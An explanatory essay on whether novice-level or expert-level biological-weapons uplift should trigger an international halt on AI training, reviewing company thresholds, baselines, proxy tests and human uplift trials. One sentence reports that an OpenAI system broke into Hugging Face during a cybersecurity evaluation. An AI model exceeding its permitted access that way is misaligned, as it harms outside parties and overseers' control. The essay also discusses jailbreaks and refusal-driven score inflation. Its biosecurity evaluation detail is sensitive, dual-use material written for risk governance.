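# Novice Uplift and Expert Uplift as Biological Weapons Triggers for an International AI Training Halt

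## Uplift, capability thresholds and training halts

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), publish policies that list dangerous abilities and the precautions they plan to take once a model has them. Both companies' policies set two thresholds for help with biological weapons. One covers helping people with some technical training make an existing agent, and the other covers helping specialists make a new or more dangerous one. Some researchers have proposed that states agree to stop training more capable models before the technology advances beyond the means of controlling it. Such an agreement would need a trigger, and either biological threshold could serve as one.

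### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model. Measuring it requires observing performance both with and without the model, because someone who completes a hard laboratory task with a chatbot might have managed with a search engine and a textbook.

Suppose 2 of 100 people succeed at a task without the model, and 6 of another 100 similar people succeed with it. This is a threefold uplift and an absolute gain of 4 percentage points. A rise from 2 to 6 in 10,000 is also threefold, but the gain is only 0.04 points. Going from 50 to 54 in 100 gives the original 4-point gain with a ratio of 1.08. The absolute gain is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. With a 4-point gain, that is 40 if a thousand people try and less than one if ten do.

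Small trials measure uplift poorly. If a trial had 100 people in each group and the model made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least as large as 2 successes without the model and 6 with it about one time in seven. Reliably detecting a true rise in the success rate from 2% to 6% would take nearly 400 people in each group.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading chatbots of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, but with only nine successes in total it is very imprecise, and the result is compatible with anything from a fourfold drop to a 2.6-fold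 rise. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that a chatbot raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The control group in that trial had the 2025 web with chatbots blocked. This was the baseline, meaning the tools a person is assumed to have without the model. A different baseline changes the measured uplift even when the new model stays the same. In the earlier example, suppose the rise from 2 to 6 successes came in four steps, one with each yearly release.

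| Tools in use | Successes per 100 people | Ratio to the previous row | Ratio to no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2 | – | – |
| First release | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second release | 4 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Third release | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Fourth release | 6 | 1.2 | 3 |

The fourth release triples the success rate compared with using no model, although each release looks like only a modest improvement on the one before, and a more modest one each time. A developer that measured only against last year's products could therefore pass through any level of danger without ever reporting a large uplift.

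Both companies guard against this by fixing the baseline in the past. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its novice threshold relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for novel weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Researchers find these fixed baselines harder to recreate each year. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on every device and on the network, but four people in the internet-only group still reported using AI occasionally.

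The fixed baseline determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, but other companies' releases can still affect what happens next. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Under that policy, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

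### What a capability threshold leaves out

A capability threshold describes, in advance, an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to call for a response. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which refer only to what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which cap the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use risk thresholds. US aviation rules, for example, hold that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

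Models with the same capability can pose very different risks. A model that raises the chance of a successful attack from 2% to 6% poses little risk if almost nobody tries, but a serious risk if thousands do. The risk also depends on how many people an attack would kill and how fast health authorities would respond. Good safeguards reduce the risk without changing the capability. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to set capability thresholds, and then acting mainly on those thresholds, which evaluators can test.

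OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave partial credit for that definition and noted that OpenAI had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds to it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the more basic problem that the novice threshold leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI's wording is "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic's is "significantly help". Neither company gives a number, so it is unclear whether 4 extra successes per 100 would be enough.

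### Proxy evaluations and the rule-out standard

Developers cannot directly test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, because a realistic test would require people to make one. They rely instead on proxy evaluations, harmless tests whose results they take as a sign of the dangerous ability. OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have crossed the line. An internal advisory group can then ask for deeper evidence, such as laboratory studies. The least realistic proxies are exam-style questions put to the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) was more realistic because it gave benchmark tasks to people, 10 from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds, though all the work took place on a computer. Hong and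 colleagues went further by having novices carry out stand-in tasks in a real laboratory, and found that the models gave them only modest help despite strong benchmark scores. Proxies can also underestimate a model's ability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since users keep finding ways to get better performance from a model.

Because the evidence is so indirect, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under the rule-out standard, a threshold counts as crossed when tests can no longer show that it has not been. The pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues is a 1.4-fold rise, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling of success, a regulator who demanded positive proof would find it uncrossed, since the data do not firmly establish any benefit. A regulator who applied the rule-out standard would treat it as crossed, since the range includes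 a doubling. Anthropic moved towards the rule-out standard in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold. OpenAI applied the standard to cyberattacks in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announcing on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached Critical, its highest danger level. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had, so the standard gave a little over three weeks' warning. The standard will also give false alarms, for instance when the tests have become too easy for a model. A false alarm that leads to extra filtering does little harm, but one that stopped training in several countries would do far more, so a standard that suits one response may not suit another.

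### Four responses to a crossed threshold

The mildest response is to release the model with deployment safeguards, such as refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), account monitoring, and fuller access for users the company has vetted. OpenAI requires such safeguards before it releases a model that has crossed its novice threshold. Anthropic uses similar ones and pays outsiders who find ways around them. Ordinary users keep nearly all the benefit of the model. The protection lasts only as long as the safeguards resist determined users and nobody steals the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), because a thief could run the model on other machines without the company's filters and monitoring.

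A developer can also finish a model and decline to release it, as OpenAI's policy implies for a model that crosses the novice uplift threshold and whose safeguards prove inadequate. This prevents misuse by customers, but the model stays on the company's servers, where employees can use it and intruders may reach it.

Protection during development covers a model whether or not the company plans to sell it. After its August finding, OpenAI moved Astra's testing into isolated environments, restricted its access to networks, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new rules. It also extended automated monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power being monitored. Training can continue under these measures, but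 more slowly and at greater expense.

The last response is a training halt, which stops further training of more capable models. OpenAI's policy provides for one at its Critical level, and the company came close to one in August 2026, though over cybersecurity rather than biology. One of its systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the Astra results followed. In a partial halt, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. By September 1 it was preparing Astra, a model at the highest danger level, for release with stronger safeguards.

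A training halt prevents the next model, so the case for a halt depends on what further training would add. The model that triggered the halt already exists, and only the other three responses affect it.

### One company's halt and an agreed one

A company's leadership can halt training on its own within a day and resume it just as easily, but the decision binds no other company. Anthropic once accepted this limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 restated its 2023 public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In its 2026 policy the company withdrew the unconditional promise, reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development in defined circumstances,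 such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each laboratory might prefer that all slow down, yet each loses ground by slowing down alone.

An agreement among states would remove much of that difficulty if the states with the leading developers joined and could check on one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used in training and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead defines pacing in terms of capability, as control over when AIs above a specified capability level are developed,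 whether in one country or internationally.

The two approaches require different evidence. Inspectors can count chips from outside a company, at least in principle, but someone has to test a model to learn what it can do. A biological trigger depends on such tests, even if limits on computing power then enforce the halt, so governments would have to accept or repeat test results on a model that belongs to a company in another country. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends that any such threshold be at least specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. A company can use a looser definition because it interprets its own rules, but rival states would have a strong incentive to exploit the ambiguity.

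A model crosses the novice threshold (OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1) when it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training make known biological agents. It crosses the expert threshold (OpenAI's Critical, Anthropic's CB-2) when it meaningfully helps trained specialists make novel or enhanced ones. If states agreed to halt training, which threshold should trigger the halt?

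## What the novice threshold covers

OpenAI places a model at its High level for biology when the model gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and the help is measured against the tools of 2021. OpenAI published this wording in April 2025. In August 2026 it was still using the same High and Critical levels to grade new models, in that case for cyberattack capability.

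Anthropic draws its equivalent line where an AI system can "significantly help" individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, create or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This wording is from version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026 and the newest that Anthropic had listed by mid-November. The label CB-1 does not appear in the policy, but *CB Threat Models*, a page of unofficial notes on one of the company's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), applies it to almost identical wording. The older label, CBRN-3, also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had narrowed its analysis because knowledge speeds up chemical and biological weapons far more than the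 other two, which depend on access to materials.

Google DeepMind, the third large developer, defines its threshold by consequences. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "CBRN uplift level 1" at the point where a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in the company's reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compared members' policies as of May 2025 and found slight variations on a single core threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". These variations matter for anyone who wants to turn the threshold into a rule.

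| Definition | Whom the model helps | To do what | How much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain, and deploy, potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
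| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out the company's reference scenarios | Enough to add severe expected harm | No generative AI |
| Frontier Model Forum, consensus | Individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise | Obtain, produce or deploy biological threats | "Significantly" | Other available resources |

A model that helps novices make an agent but not deploy it crosses OpenAI's threshold and the Forum's. On a literal reading, it does not cross Anthropic's, which requires help with both. OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions also cover chemical weapons, so a model with little knowledge of biology could formally cross either threshold, although OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for the whole category.

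The consensus is also that crossing the threshold calls for a modest response. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not get a novice past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory, so it recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further risk assessment and safeguards. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development.

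### Who counts as a novice

OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude people with no technical education from their definitions of a novice, so a model could cross the threshold while remaining useless to most of the public. Under Microsoft's policy, as the Frontier Model Forum summarised it in 2025, a model reached the High level if it gave meaningful help with a known weapon to a "medium-skilled" actor, such as someone with a STEM education. It reached the Critical level if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled actor. OpenAI's typical novice is thus Microsoft's medium-skilled actor, and one company can rate a model Critical that another would rate High.

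Google DeepMind classifies people by resources rather than training, which groups them in yet another way. An unemployed virologist with no money is a low-resourced actor but not a novice. A wealthy enthusiast with a chemistry degree is a novice but may have too much money to count as medium-resourced.

The importance of training depends on how much of laboratory work people can learn only by doing it, known as tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that it is much of a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and argue that language models can put into words much of what makes such projects succeed. Making an explosive is a poor comparison for producing a living agent, so the case doesn't settle the question for biology. If they are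 right, though, the gap between novice and specialist is narrower than the definitions imply, and a model needs to provide less help to close it.

### How much help, and compared with what

The Frontier Model Forum treats the meaning of "significant" as an open question and suggests that the industry agree on one. Companies set numerical thresholds for particular tests. In one Anthropic trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude without its safeguards. Specialists graded the plans, and Anthropic set 2.8-fold uplift as the score that would indicate a need for stronger protections. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so the group with Claude would have had to average 70%. This threshold is precise, but it applies to written plans, and nobody knows how many more attacks would succeed at that level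 of uplift.

Some companies also require dependable success. In 2025 Amazon's threshold required that a non-specialist could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta's required that small cells could "consistently" carry out complex laboratory work. A rise from 2 to 6 successes per 100 novices might count as meaningful, but a 6% success rate would be far from reliable.

Baselines vary even more. The CBRN-3 threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum summarised it, compared full access to a model with the online resources of 2023, and it assumed attackers with funding, up to a year of time and no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic's current entry for known weapons includes none of these details, and only the entry for novel weapons keeps the 2023 comparison. In the February risk report, Anthropic described the threat as uplift well beyond what is "currently available on the public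 internet". If that phrase sets the baseline, the baseline changes every year, and faster as rival chatbots improve.

The Forum accepts the case for fixing the baseline in a past year, but warns that a fixed year may become less appropriate as other risks and defences change. For states, the choice of year also affects how much chatbot help counts towards the threshold. A 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so all the help that chatbots now give counts. Under a 2023 baseline some of it may not, depending on whether that year's chatbots count as online resources.

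### The threat model: more attackers

OpenAI describes the harm behind the novice threshold as a significant rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks by non-state groups using known agents. A model at the High level worsens existing dangers, whereas one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger.

Novices dominate this account because there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt an attack if it looked feasible, and that a country has 10,000 relevant specialists and 10 million people with a basic technical education. There would be 0.01 would-be attackers among the specialists and 10 in the larger group. If half of the specialists' attempts succeeded and only 2% of the novices' did, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.005 for specialists and 0.2 for novices. A model that raised the novices' chance of success to 6% would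 raise their expected successes to 0.6. More people may also try once success looks likelier, which would raise that number further.

These numbers are invented, and the first is the least well supported because there have been so few attempts. Anthropic notes that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and have caused limited casualties. Based on preliminary analysis, it judges that AI could materially raise the likelihood of such attacks, but it acknowledges a great deal of uncertainty about the methods.

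This account has shaped how companies protect their models. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for such models did not have to stop theft by insiders, including those working for a state. The company reasoned that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole subject) is more likely than theft to give them that access. Google DeepMind similarly argues that the people who would gain the most uplift are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. Both arguments assume that a thief would keep the model private, but a thief who published the weights would give everyone access to an unguarded version at once.

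### Known agents are not necessarily mild

Since the agents are known, their severity is documented, and it is tempting to picture the novice threshold as a matter of many small attacks and the expert threshold as a matter of one enormous one. The definitions don't support that picture. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a list of known agents in its policy, and neither excludes those that spread from person to person. (Agents that no longer circulate and would have to be reconstructed are harder to classify.)

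OpenAI illustrates its Critical level with a novel agent comparable to those in Class A, the top danger category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and describes that class as "high mortality, ease of transmission". The existing Class A agents are already known, so a model that helps novices make one of them is at High, even though that agent may be as deadly as the novel one in OpenAI's example.

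Among known weapons, Anthropic prioritizes biological agents with pandemic potential because the expected harm is substantial even if few people attempt an attack. The pandemic estimates it cites include 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19 and the deaths of 2% of the world's population from the 1918 influenza. These pandemics were not attacks, but they indicate how many people a transmissible agent can kill. Anthropic thinks chemical weapons are less likely to cause harm on this scale because an attacker would have to carry out many smaller attacks and risk detection along the way.

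When some attacks could use agents like these, the number of attacks is a poor measure of harm. If 99 attacks killed 10 people each and one killed a million, the average would be about 10,000 deaths per attack, with nearly all the deaths coming from the one. OpenAI worries about novices mostly because of how often attacks might happen, and Anthropic mostly because of how severe they might be. Anthropic's reason holds up better if attempts stay rare.

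Google DeepMind is the only one of the three to separate known threats by the scale of harm. In April 2026 it added a "tracked" level, below its main one, for uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning but criticizes the company for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm. Without that explanation, an outsider can't tell which level would cover an attack that killed a hundred people.

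### Cases at the edge of the definition

OpenAI's wording covers a biologist with a PhD in an unrelated field, such as grassland ecology, since "anyone" with a basic relevant background includes people with more than that. Anthropic's example of an undergraduate degree suggests somebody less trained, but it makes sense to treat her as a novice too, because she is not a specialist in the relevant work. Suppose a model raises success from 2 to 3 in 100 among people with only an undergraduate degree and from 10 to 20 in 100 among people like her. A trial that recruited only the first group would report a gain of one percentage point and miss the group that gained ten. Such people are a realistic concern, since CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the users Anthropic had blocked were scientists. Evaluators should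 therefore test several levels of training and treat the threshold as crossed if any group short of specialists gains enough.

Five novices working together fall under Anthropic's definition because it covers "individuals or groups", and OpenAI's "actors" can be read the same way. Measuring a group's chance of success is harder. If each of the five had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10%, and raising each person's chance to 6% would lift it to about 27%. That is a gain of 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for a single novice, though the ratio is slightly lower. Real groups would share the work, so their odds could be better or worse than this. A trial that scores people one by one, as Hong and colleagues' did, cannot measure this. Five novices still don't amount to an expert team. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions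 of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

A novice can hire a contract laboratory instead of learning the skills. Such laboratories existed in 2021, so only what the model adds to the arrangement should count as uplift. It is unclear whether the "tools" in OpenAI's baseline include paid services, and Google DeepMind's definition would depend on what the novice could afford. The laboratory's own checks on its customers also affect the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering such protections along the whole supply chain, many of which have nothing to do with AI. If no people do the work, OpenAI's Critical level can apply. It covers a model that, connected to equipment, can complete the full production cycle of a regulated agent without human intervention, so automating the laboratory can move a known agent up to the higher threshold.

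The hardest case is a model that only saves time. OpenAI requires assistance that "enables" novices to create a threat, and a novice who would have managed anyway, more slowly, has strictly speaking gained no new ability. But OpenAI takes a broader view elsewhere in the same framework, where one criterion for tracking a danger is that the outcome could not have happened "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without frontier AI, and slower work costs more. The Frontier Model Forum counts a meaningful reduction in the time that low-skill attackers need. Anthropic also appears to give time some weight. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, it judged that one model had probably crossed CB-1 partly because of the "substantial time" the model saves even experts.

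The old CBRN-3 assumption of up to a year offers a way to decide when saved time counts as a new ability. If a project takes a novice 18 months without the model and 10 months with it, the model has given the novice a new ability, because the novice can finish within a year only with its help. If the project takes 8 months without the model and 5 with it, the novice could already finish within a year, so the model has enabled nothing. Any time limit is somewhat arbitrary, but including one in an agreement would at least give every evaluator the same answer.

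## Whether current models give novices real uplift

Since mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have treated their strongest models as past the novice threshold, and by October 2026 Anthropic was treating even its small, fast model that way. In most cases the companies did this because they could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and neither claimed to have shown that one had. More direct evidence comes from trials in which novices worked with and without models. Novices gained a great deal on computer-based tasks, but their gains in a real laboratory were small and uncertain. The largest trials of both kinds used models from mid-2025.

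### The first precautionary decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections that its policy then attached to the novice threshold. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, but its policy called for them unless it could rule out that need. It had ruled out the need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while warning that this might be harder for the next ones. It kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

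The most realistic evidence behind the decision was Anthropic's trial of weapon planning with and without Claude. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had 8 to 10 people each, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, a primer that summarises the models' system card, reports that plans by people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, against 25% for the internet-only group, a 2.53-fold uplift. Anthropic judged this too close to its 2.8-fold threshold to rule out the danger. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same release, reached only 1.70-fold and was released under the lighter protections.

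Both averages had an uncertainty of 13 points either way, so the range for Opus 4 included the 70% that would have met the mark. In a group of ten, a single plan scoring 70 points higher would have raised the average from 63% to 70%. The trial couldn't distinguish a model just below the mark from one just above it, so it was reasonable to treat Opus 4 as if it had met the mark. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reasoning in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying the company wasn't certain the model posed a severe risk but hadn't ruled out that it could help a novice terrorist. His example of a novice was Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

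Soon after the release, Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether tests like these track the danger at all. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic conceded that written plans are imperfect proxies, since a real attempt also depends on materials, persistence and practical skill. But it pointed out that a 2023 experiment with a similar design had found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model, so the results had changed in under two years.

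In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer for the user. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the product as High while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote in a social media post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing it without comprehensive protections would still have been "deeply irresponsible." The following month OpenAI described the evidence on the reasoning version of GPT-5 in almost the same words as in the system card.

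In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, lists rating a model High without definitive evidence among the practices that other developers should copy. This practice is easy to agree with when a false alarm leads only to some extra filtering and security.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores on the novice-level tests

OpenAI had far more test data by September 2026, when it published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, but its verdict was still precautionary. It treated the model as High in biology, not Critical. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of a novice's main difficulties is learning practical laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge, so it ran four tests of that knowledge, all on the model alone.

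| Type of test | Questions | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Troubleshooting published procedures, written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures, written answers | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

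Three of the marks are roughly the score of a specialist at the 80th percentile, and the 80% mark is the score specialists would get if the most common expert answer to each question counted as theirs. On the virology test, 36 specialists averaged 22.1%, less than half of Astra's score. The questions are hard partly because a response gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones.

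OpenAI counts Astra as above its mark on three of the four tests, but Astra's unadjusted scores are above the mark on two. The difference comes from refusals. OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, and in the unadjusted scores a refusal earns no credit even if the model knows the answer. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

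On the 60-question test, this adjustment determines whether Astra reaches the mark. Astra scored 38 (63.33%) without it and 54 (90%) with it, because the adjustment counts as successes the 16 questions on which Astra refused or gave a deliberately incomplete reply. The mark is equivalent to 48 correct answers, so Astra would have reached it by knowing the answers to 10 of those 16. It probably would have, since it was right on 38 of the 44 questions it did answer, unless the questions it refused were much harder than the others. On the other three tests, the adjustment changes the size of the gap but not which side of the mark the model is on.

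Counting refusals as successes gives an upper bound on a model's ability, which a company needs to rule out a danger, but it is a bad way to track progress. A model that refused every question would score 100%, and Astra refused notably more often than its predecessors on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training, not greater ability. It would be cleaner to test a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, as OpenAI does for its Critical-level tests. An agreement between states would need to require this, because otherwise a developer could raise or lower its score substantially by adjusting how often the model refuses.

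OpenAI also suspects that the last two tests in the table are saturated or close to it, meaning that models score too high for the results to distinguish strong models from stronger ones, and is considering retiring both. A saturated test cannot show that a future model is below the mark, or how far above it a model is. Of the remaining two tests, Astra is well above the mark on one and clearly below it on the other. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that it should treat the model as High as a precaution, but added that laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

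### Claude in 2026

Anthropic's latest assessments are no firmer. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its top model for vetted users, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the novice threshold. It treated Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 because the model is generally more capable than earlier models it had already put in that class. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology troubleshooting test, much like Astra. It also scored 81% and 87% on two long, multi-step virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 80% notable. Results on a third test were mixed, and Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores reflect real-world success. Overall, Anthropic judged that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold.

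The two companies use different marks for the virology test. Anthropic uses the average expert's score, 22.1%, and OpenAI uses 31%, so a score of 25% would have been notable at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. Both current models score far above either mark, so the difference doesn't matter today, but governments would have to settle on one mark to write such a test into an agreement.

Anthropic also treated later Claude models as CB-1, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to the summaries it published up to October (Anthropic, 2026). It ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, and no trials with people, because that small model is not at the frontier. Anthropic has also said that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections are in place. That is a sensible use of testers' time if the only consequence is a filter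 that is already running, but it also means that, sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic still had not established whether any of its models crosses the threshold. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, notes that the company's assessment now concentrates on help for experts, and asks it to scale up its evaluations with people.

### Novices at a computer

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and few developers have run them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, credited only Anthropic with such a trial among seven large developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside groups ran the two most informative trials since then.

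Researchers from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran the study on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the 10 participants from outside the sciences answered questions over two months, alternating between using models and using the internet alone. The 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds typically did one longer programming task each, either with models or with the internet alone. Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

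People with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as people without them, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% without models, a 3.4-fold increase. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and specialists without them 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the specialists on two of the other three tests with expert scores. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because they had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, while the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

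The models made no difference on one of the eight tests, a long exercise on which the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. They suspect that the models had less to add because participants only had to read the paper, not search for it, although the researchers had accidentally left out part of this test's instructions. If their explanation is right, a good part of the uplift on the other tests came from finding the right information quickly.

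The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, a few found some of the questions posted online, and one of the two groups was very small. Still, the gain was large and appeared on seven of the eight tests. Among participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

### Novices in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested the same generation of models in a working laboratory. Most of its 153 participants were undergraduates, half of them in biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They worked alone, without instruction, on five stand-in tasks. The researchers provided models without the usual safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

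Nearly the same share of each group completed the main sequence, 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, but people with models tended to get further. A larger share of the group with models got through on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. The researchers estimated the probability that models helped people advance at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. On the task where models helped most, 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

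The work proved harder than expected, which left the trial too small. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with model access to complete the sequence, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that models give no help. It is somewhat better evidence against very large help, because the pooled estimate suggests that a gain of more than 2.62-fold on a typical task is unlikely.

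The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the laboratory was fully equipped and stocked, and participants practised separate stages without having to join them together. It was also harder in some ways. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours or just under four weeks of full-time work, whereas Anthropic, in its old threshold, assumed an attacker with up to a year. They could not study between sessions and had only four hours of training in using the models. OpenAI, in its threat model for ChatGPT Agent, assumes that an attacker would need to use the model persistently for weeks or months.

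An earlier and much smaller trial also found no uplift. In 2024 Anthropic gave basic laboratory tasks to eight people, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think, which would leave less for a model to add on simple work. With only eight participants, the trial cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

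### How strong test scores and weak laboratory gains fit together

A model's test score can overstate what a novice can do with its help, even on tasks that involve no lab work. On one of the computer-based tests, a model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. The novices often mixed good suggestions with their own guesses and judged the results poorly. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

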